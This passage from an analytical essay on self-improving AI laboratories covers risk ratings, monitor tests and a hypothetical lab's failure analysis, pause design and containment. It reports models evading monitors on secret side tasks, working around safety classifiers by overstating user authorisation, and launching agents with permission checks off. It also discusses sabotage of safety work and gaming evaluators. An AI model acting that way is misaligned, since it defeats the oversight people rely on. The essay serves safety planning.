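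Mowshowitz thought in February that Anthropic's evaluation process was breaking down, but he has come to value the reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong to be sceptical at first, because the company disclosed alarming information it could have kept to itself.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from that summer's models very low but not fully negligible. Later ratings changed as follows.

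| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | More capable, more autonomous and better at working around restrictions |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low | No new worrying behaviour, and not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | All models as of 15 July | Low | Greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |
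| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low | No change from August |

Anthropic raised the risk rating in August because it had become less sure of its own evidence, not because of Opus 5.5. That model had the best results of any so far on the company's main alignment test, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and describes the change as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. The distinction is thin, since the incidents were evidence of what the models do when a test environment is not what its designers believed. Raising the rating was still the right decision, but the ratings have no numbers attached, so nobody can say how much further the risk would have to rise to become "moderate".

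Eight claims support the August rating, including that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, that known misalignment will cause little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The rating therefore depends heavily on that misalignment being absent.

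Part of the argument that Claude has no such fault comes from experience with earlier Claude models. This is the weakest kind of support when models help to build one another, because a model could pass an undetected fault to its successor, and its apparently good record would still count in the successor's favour.

Test results have already cast doubt on the claim about hiding. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in up to 15 per cent of attempts against the monitor then in use, which ran on Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor, running on Opus 4.8, and succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts when it did not reason in writing first and 13.9 per cent when it did. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release.

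That is a reasonable reading of mixed results, but the company kept pace only by upgrading the monitor. At a success rate of 22 per cent, a model that sabotaged one project after another would soon be caught, but a single successful act may be enough if it changes the training code for the next generation.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also found misbehaviour in ordinary use. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The model seemed to be trying to finish its task, which is reassuring about its motives. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored, but that figure excludes any the monitor missed.

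### Claude as an alignment researcher

Like OpenAI's former Superalignment team, Anthropic hopes that AI can do much of the safety work. In April 2026 it asked a group of Claude agents to study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied for the OpenAI team. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by the same measure as that earlier study, the share of the performance gap recovered.

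In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the supervisor scored 60 and the ceiling was 90, the people would have reached about 67 and the agents about 89. Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents were very good at raising a score on a small system, but this does not show that their method would work on the model a company wants to align.

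*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) covered a wider range of problems, targeting ten failures and involving 28 human researchers. Ten problems are much better evidence than one, because a method that exploits a quirk of a single task is unlikely to succeed on all of them. But ten is still a small number to support a claim of reliability. Even if agents fixed ten out of ten randomly chosen failures, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with agents being unable to fix about one in four.

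The choice of targets also limits what such a study can support, because someone has already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, which may be the hardest part of the work. An automated researcher that repairs known faults would be very useful in an improvement loop, where the same kinds of fault recur, but it might not find faults that nobody has listed. People would also have to check its repairs for the conditional misalignment described earlier.

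If the automated researcher is a Claude model, it may miss the faults it shares with the model it is repairing. Developers could test for this by planting the same fault in both models and checking whether the researcher reports it.

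## What a safety analysis of a self-improving project should cover

A laboratory can do most of its failure analysis before it starts an improvement loop, and many of its entries can come from the cases so far. A hypothetical laboratory, with invented figures, has 60 staff and 2,000 agents. The agents propose changes to the code and data behind the next model, test them in experiments, and merge the ones that work, about 200 a week, into the version everyone builds on. At the end of each week the laboratory trains an updated model from the merged version, and the agents then run on that model. At this rate, 80 generations take about a year and a half.

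### A harmless change that becomes a fault

The laboratory screens every data file before each training run, although most files haven't changed since the last one. One agent proposes skipping any file that has already passed. In an experiment, the change saves 6 per cent of the run's time and leaves the test scores the same, so it is easy to accept.

Three weeks later, another agent adds records of successful work to one of the approved files. In some of these records, an agent finished its task by using a password that belonged to a different job. The screen would have removed those records, but it skips the file because the file's name is on the approved list, so the next model is trained on them.

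Analysts doing an FMEA of the screening program would probably list "the screen misses bad text" as a failure, but might well leave out "the screen never runs". To find the second failure, they have to ask what each change relies on. Skipping approved files relies on those files staying the same, an assumption nobody wrote down. An easy fix is to store a digital fingerprint of the file's contents with each approval and skip the file only if the fingerprint still matches.

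The analysts could also have set a stopping rule that no training run starts while any file lacks a current approval. This rule would work even if they had never imagined an agent adding to an old file, because it depends on the state of the data, not on how it got that way.

The table applies the same approach to each step of the loop.

| Step | Failure | Effect | How staff would notice | Safeguard | Stop when |
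|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | An agent removes a check and describes the change as a speed-up | Later changes face fewer checks | Automatic list of changes to protected files | Agents cannot write to files that hold limits, logs or tests | An agent tries to get around a refusal |
| Modify and run | An experiment uses unapproved computing power or reaches an outside system | Unmonitored research, or damage to other organisations | Comparison of computing time used and approved; network records | Closed network and a fixed budget for each job | 0.1% of the week's computing time is unexplained, or any outside connection occurs |
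| Evaluate | A change exploits the test | A worse model becomes the parent of the next | Scores on hidden tests fall behind scores on open ones | Evaluator on machines the agents cannot reach | The gap exceeds 3 points |
| Select | Changes that pass separately do harm together | A fault enters that no single change explains | Tests of the merged version | Current tests on the whole version, and a fallback that passes them | No available version passes |
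| Retain | Notes or generated data contain a shortcut | Later models learn it | Records of where each item came from | Approval tied to the item's contents | Any training data lacks a current approval |
| Deploy | The new model behaves worse at work than in tests | Agents with real permissions act on a hidden fault | Comparison of logged work with test behaviour | 20 agents use the new model first | The monitor confirms an attempt to hide an action |

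A person can observe each condition in the last column without judging the agent's motives. If the condition were something like "serious safety concerns", two people could read the same log and disagree about whether to stop. The plan also has to define stopping. In this laboratory, it means that merging and training end, agents lose permission to run experiments, and a named person who was not responsible for the affected work decides when to restart.

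The analysis should also check the plan's numbers. If the open and hidden sets each have 1,000 equally difficult tests and the model solves about half of them, the hidden score would fall at least 3 points behind the open score by chance in roughly one generation in eleven. That makes about seven false alarms in 80 generations, and staff might learn to ignore the alarm. With 10,000 tests in each set, such false alarms would almost disappear.

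### The command to pause

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied STPA to frontier AI in general, but an analyst can also use it to examine a single command. For this laboratory, the most important command is the one to pause the agents.

The losses to avoid are damage to other organisations and a hidden fault in later models. The hazard is that agents keep working after leaving their permitted environment. A duty engineer can send a pause command to the scheduler, the program that starts and stops the agents' jobs. A monitor tracks the agents' actions and alerts the engineer. The analysts then ask how the pause could go wrong.

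| Problem with the pause | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer does not give it | Forty agents work together, but their alerts look like forty minor problems | The monitor groups alerts by shared files, services and targets |
| It does harm | The pause also shuts down the monitor while agents elsewhere keep running | The monitor runs on a separate system |
| It comes too late | The engineer waits for a manager to approve it | The engineer can pause alone, and a pause follows automatically if nobody answers |
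| It ends too soon | Staff repair one flaw and restart, but the agents' notes about other flaws remain | Restarting requires clean storage and new passwords |

The first and last rows resemble what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. In both, the engineer may follow the correct procedure but misunderstand the situation. The engineer needs better feedback, such as a display of which agents have exchanged files, rather than more training on the procedure.

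The agents in this laboratory can also merge code. If the shared code includes the scheduler or the alert-grouping program, the diagram needs an arrow from the agents to their own controls. The laboratory can reduce this problem by keeping the whole pause mechanism outside the code that agents may edit, and by redrawing the diagram whenever a change creates a new connection between an agent and a service. Keeping the pause mechanism separate makes the loop less general, since agents can't improve the software that controls them, but people can improve it at their own pace.

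### Monitoring

For each action, the log should record the command that ran, the files and network addresses it touched, the computing time it used, the version of the model, and any written reasoning. The computer that carries out the command should write this record to storage where agents can't edit or delete it. An agent's own account of its work is useful for studying what the agent reports, but it can't be the main record of what the agent did.

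If a laboratory runs 2,000 agents and each produces 50,000 words a day, reading all 100 million words would take 1,000 people reading 100,000 words a day each, so AI monitors have to do most of the reading. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one model reviewed another's actions and tried to tell whether the other model was secretly pursuing a second task. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent.

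If a laboratory upgrades its agents every week, an old monitor will gradually fall behind them, but a monitor built on the newest model may share their faults. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. The laboratory could use two monitors, one built on its newest model and one from a different developer, and plant misbehaviour in the logs every generation to measure how much each monitor misses.

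People should still read some of the logs, mainly to estimate how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitors miss and to keep up with the agents' research. Reading a random sample is a poor way to catch rare, serious misbehaviour. Suppose the agents complete 20,000 sessions a day and staff read 200 at random. If ten of a day's sessions contain serious misbehaviour, staff have only about a 10 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. But over a month they would read 6,000 sessions, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate at which monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour.

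The speed of monitoring matters as much as its accuracy. After the breach, OpenAI set targets of 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for a decision. At that pace, 2,000 agents that each take one action a minute would take 120,000 actions before the pause. Because monitoring can come too late, actions that are hard to reverse, such as opening an outside connection or starting a large training run, should need approval in advance.

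Outsiders can test a monitoring system without publishing its details. METR completed such a test of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026, according to METR's own *Featured Research* list. A laboratory could ask outside testers to try to get a harmful change past the monitor and merged, then add each success to its failure table.

### Containment

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways agents could sabotage safety work. They could put dangerous goals into the training data they generate, falsify safety experiments, add bugs to code, or fail to report the misbehaviour of a model they were asked to evaluate. Each kind of sabotage needs a different permission. An agent that generates training data does not need to approve it, and an agent that runs a safety experiment does not need to write the summary people use to make their decision.

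Splitting the permissions among copies of one model gives less protection than splitting them among people. The copies may share a fault, and they may cooperate if they can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did. So the laboratory also needs to limit communication between roles and have a person or an unrelated model handle at least one step in every approval.

Computing power needs the same kind of control, because an agent permitted to run experiments could train a model of its own. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that would reveal large-scale misuse of computing power by internal agents. If the laboratory has 10,000 chips, 1 per cent of them would give an unapproved project 16,800 chip-hours a week. That could be enough for serious research, so the stopping limit in the table is a tenth of that.

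To protect the model's weights, the laboratory could limit how much data leaves its servers. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and no more than 1 gigabyte a day can leave, copying them out would take about 1,000 days. Compression would shorten this considerably, but the limit would still give staff more time to notice the copying. A thief could also carry out a disk, so the laboratory would need other security measures too.

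The evaluator needs the strictest limits. In this laboratory it runs on machines where no agent has an account. It accepts a finished model, runs the tests and returns a rounded score. Only people can change its code, and two must approve each change. Even a rounded score leaks some information. If agents submit 200 versions a week, they receive 16,000 scores over 80 generations and could learn what scores well on the hidden tests without seeing a question. The laboratory should limit the number of submissions and regularly replace the tests.

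### Staged testing

The laboratory should not hand over the whole loop at once. It could move through the following levels, with a test before each.

1. Agents propose changes, while people run the experiments and merge the results.
2. Agents run experiments in a closed environment, and people still decide what to merge.
3. Agents merge changes into a separate copy, and people decide each week whether to train a model from it.
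4. The new model runs 20 agents, then 200, then all 2,000.

Before a model moves up a level, it has to pass hidden tests, the monitors have to catch a set share of planted misbehaviour, and testers have to let the model attack the environment that will contain it. Passing at one level doesn't show how the model will behave with the permissions it gains at the next, so it has to pass new tests there.

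If a model fails, the laboratory goes back to the most recent version that passes the current tests and restores clean copies of its notes and training data. Staff should practise this beforehand, because relying on a backup that nobody has ever restored is another case of assuming that things will go well.

The laboratory has to retest after any change that could affect safety, including changes to the tests, the monitor or the permissions. Testing each of the week's 200 changes separately would miss harmful combinations. The laboratory can't test every combination, because there are 19,900 pairs and far more groups of three. It can test the merged version and, if that fails, remove half of the changes at a time until it finds the cause.

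### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that one test is a realistic rehearsal of a whole generation, and that the loop fails the test if a harmful change gets through. If the true chance of failure is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A loop that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9 per cent, of passing 300 independent tests. A loop with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass them all, so passing all 300 gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not establish that.

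A 1 per cent risk sounds small until the loop repeats it. Over 80 independent generations, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%.

To hold the total risk to 1 per cent, each generation's risk has to satisfy (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.99, which gives p of about 0.0126 per cent. The number of clean tests needed to support that bound is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 24,000.

| Total risk over 80 generations | Allowed risk per generation | Clean tests needed per generation |
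|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | 300 |
| 10% | 0.13% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.0126% | 24,000 |

At 24,000 tests per generation, the laboratory would have to rehearse the loop 1.9 million times to run it 80 times. If each test covered only one merged change, the laboratory would need about 4.8 million clean tests per generation, because at 200 changes a week there would be 16,000 chances for a harmful change to get through.

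These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If staff generate 24,000 tests from 100 templates, a model that handles the templates well may pass nearly all the tests, but this is much weaker evidence than passing 24,000 independent tests. The calculations also assume that the tests are representative. Clean results are weak evidence if the model can recognise a test, or if real work contains a kind of failure that the tests leave out.

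The 55 per cent estimate assumes that generations fail independently, so it could be too high or too low. Generations with the same strengths and weaknesses may tend to fail together, in which case the chance of at least one failure is lower but repeated failures are more likely. If a failure in one generation makes failures in others less likely, the chance of at least one could be as high as 80 per cent.

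Selecting a version because it passed the tests causes a further problem. A version with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 tests by luck. If the loop submits 30 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 78 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level applies only to a single version chosen before testing. The laboratory should test the selected version on 300 new tests, reject it if it fails any of them, and not reuse those tests on the next candidate.

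Few projects could run enough tests to justify 80 unattended generations by testing alone. Adding a second safeguard helps much more than adding tests. Suppose that 300 clean tests bound the chance of a harmful change at 1 per cent, and that a monitor catches all of 300 planted harmful changes, which bounds its miss rate at 1 per cent. If the two safeguards fail independently, the risk per generation is at most 0.01 per cent, and the total over 80 generations is about 0.8 per cent. This takes 600 tests a generation instead of the 24,000 that testing alone would need, although the guaranteed chance that both bounds hold falls to 90 per cent.

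That reduction depends on the monitor being different from the evaluator. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of the harmful changes that get past the evaluator, the total risk rises to about 7.7 per cent. The monitor should therefore be tested on planted changes that the evaluator has already missed.

### Proposed minimum requirements

Clymer and colleagues based their paper on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. The paper sets out two thresholds and the measures developers should have ready before reaching each one.

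| Threshold | Definition | What developers should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering | Losing the agents would reduce software research more than laying off half the engineers and researchers | Understand the safety-critical details of how models are trained, tested and judged safe; be able to detect serious misuse of computing power |
| Agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Agents could reach such capabilities quickly, say within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of frontier training and help from only a handful of people | Tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks; protect critical software against theft by people or AI |

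The first threshold has an unusually concrete definition, and there is already some evidence of how close OpenAI is to it. The company asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer to one question was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, not far below the half in the definition. The comparison is rough, since the survey covered people's own teams and measured opinions rather than lost output. But OpenAI may be near the first threshold, so the two measures that go with it are due now. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

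They describe the thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, and offer no specific measure for the second. This probably made agreement easier, but it leaves a laboratory without a stopping condition. "Thoroughly understand" is also hard to enforce. The imagined laboratory could turn it into a test by picking ten merged changes at random each week and asking the responsible staff to explain each one without an agent's help. If they can explain fewer than nine, merging slows down until they can explain at least nine.

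The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that people broadly agree recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a serious security risk, but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The initiative aims to identify such thresholds with developers, evaluators and governments. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series for the initiative, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

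The permissions a laboratory gives its agents are a promising basis for a pause threshold. Measuring whether a model is capable of recursive self-improvement is difficult and slow, but an auditor can see from a list of permissions whether agents can edit their evaluator, merge code without approval or train their successor. A rule could require a laboratory to pause if the same agents can do all three. This rule would miss a very capable system with narrow permissions, so it should supplement capability tests.

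Other proposals mainly address governments. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, look for policies that would work well whether self-improvement is fast or slow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations with the same aim. Its publisher, the think tank IFP, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on these problems. These policies could make a joint pause possible, but they do not replace a laboratory's own analysis, because a government would still need to know what to inspect.

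### What outsiders can check

Sarma and colleagues find that frontier laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve their models. No system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, but without such reports it is hard to know how long that will remain true. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting of these measures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their own figures, but each company chooses what to measure.

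Outsiders have little information about how companies are working towards self-improving AI. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covered a report offering "a rare look" at this work. Chen and colleagues face a similar limit in their survey, because they can see industrial practice only through what companies publish, which leaves out the most advanced work. They consider measurement that is good enough for governance to be the field's most neglected topic.

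Interviews can reveal some of what companies leave out. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who clearly said what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release. Half expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use.

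Field found concern in 17 of the interviews that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand and respond to it. But 16 interviewees doubted at some point that improvements would feed back into further improvement. The sample is small, and people worried about recursive self-improvement may have been more willing to discuss it, so the counts don't show how common these views are in the profession. The interviews are stronger evidence that outsiders can't rely on product releases to learn what companies have built, since several interviewees work where release decisions are made.

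Field would like Congress to take testimony from AI companies under oath, and would like a government body to publish regular capability forecasts and interview company researchers anonymously. Anonymous interviews could be especially useful for failure analysis, because a researcher who knows that staff regularly ignore a certain alert might tell an interviewer long before the problem appeared in a public report.

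Even with good access, an outside assessment can be hard to check. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into the pace of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

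The missing reasoning matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. But METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so with the same share, AI's effect would be between 1.2 and 2.6 times. A company can keep going if it acts on its best estimate, but should already have its safeguards in place if it acts on the upper end of the range. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. A threshold should come with a rule for handling uncertainty, preferably one that takes effect before the best estimate reaches the threshold.

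Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold the methods behind the speed-up, but it doesn't apply to most of the figures a failure analysis would produce. The imagined laboratory could publish how often each stopping condition was met, what share of planted faults its monitors caught and how long each pause took, without helping anyone train a better model.

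Outside checks also have to keep up with the loop. An 11-week investigation of this laboratory would end 11 generations after it began. Assessors would need continuous access to the logs and the authority to test the pause without warning.

### Objections to doing the analysis

One objection is that an analysis finds only the failures that someone imagines. It has real support, as the hospital teams that overlooked missed doses showed. The analysts can at least estimate how much they have missed. Suppose that two teams work separately, one listing 30 failures and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. If every failure is equally easy to find and the teams are independent, the estimated total is

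30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and some failures are harder to imagine than others. The estimate is still useful as a warning. If the two lists had only six failures in common, the estimated total would be 120, and the teams would have many more to find.

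Many safeguards work even when the list of possible failures is incomplete. A restriction on outgoing data slows the theft of a model whether the thief is an AI agent, an employee or a foreign government. Anticipating a failure matters most when the laboratory couldn't easily contain or reverse it, so analysts should spend most of their time on failures of that kind.

Open-ended systems raise a harder version of this problem, as Clune, Ecoffet and Lehman recognised, because they are designed to produce surprising results. Although a laboratory can't predict every idea its agents will have, it can list what they are able to access and let them search freely inside a closed environment while people decide what leaves it. This protects better against surprising actions than against surprising discoveries, because people may approve a new training method that works without understanding its other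 effects.

The laboratory can also measure how often it is surprised. I. J. Good, who also proposed RSI, published a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations.

If the laboratory has recorded 50 incidents and 10 of them are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 20 per cent. A plan could forbid any increase in the agents' autonomy until that chance falls below, say, 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a much more capable model would make the old count less relevant. The laboratory would then have to collect new incidents at the lower level of autonomy.

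Sceptics also argue that present loops are too weak to need so much analysis. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that efforts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking recent frontier models to discover a new training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gains, although the agents had used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A test of one technique shows little about average performance, but it is good evidence that current agents can't reliably replace the people who come up with the ideas.

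Weak self-improvement loops can still do harm. The programs that bypassed STOP's sandbox used GPT-4, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't improving themselves. Loops are also getting stronger. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. It has also now rated a model High for self-improvement, according to The Random Archivist's *2027*, though this is a personal newsletter and so a weak source. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that full RSI may be less than a year away. Simple extrapolations often fail, but a project doesn't need to accept this one to see that its analysis may take longer than the time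 available.

Current agents are also better at some tasks than others, which matters for safety. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A laboratory that automates whatever agents do best would therefore automate monitoring early. Most of that work is probably checking for crashes and odd measurements, but a person doing it may also notice misbehaviour.

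The effort put into the analysis should match the system, as sceptics argue. A team whose agent edits its own prompts in a closed environment may need only a short table and an afternoon's work. Teams should extend the analysis before they allow agents to merge code, generate training data or run on a model that earlier agents helped to build, because a fault can then outlast the agent that introduced it.
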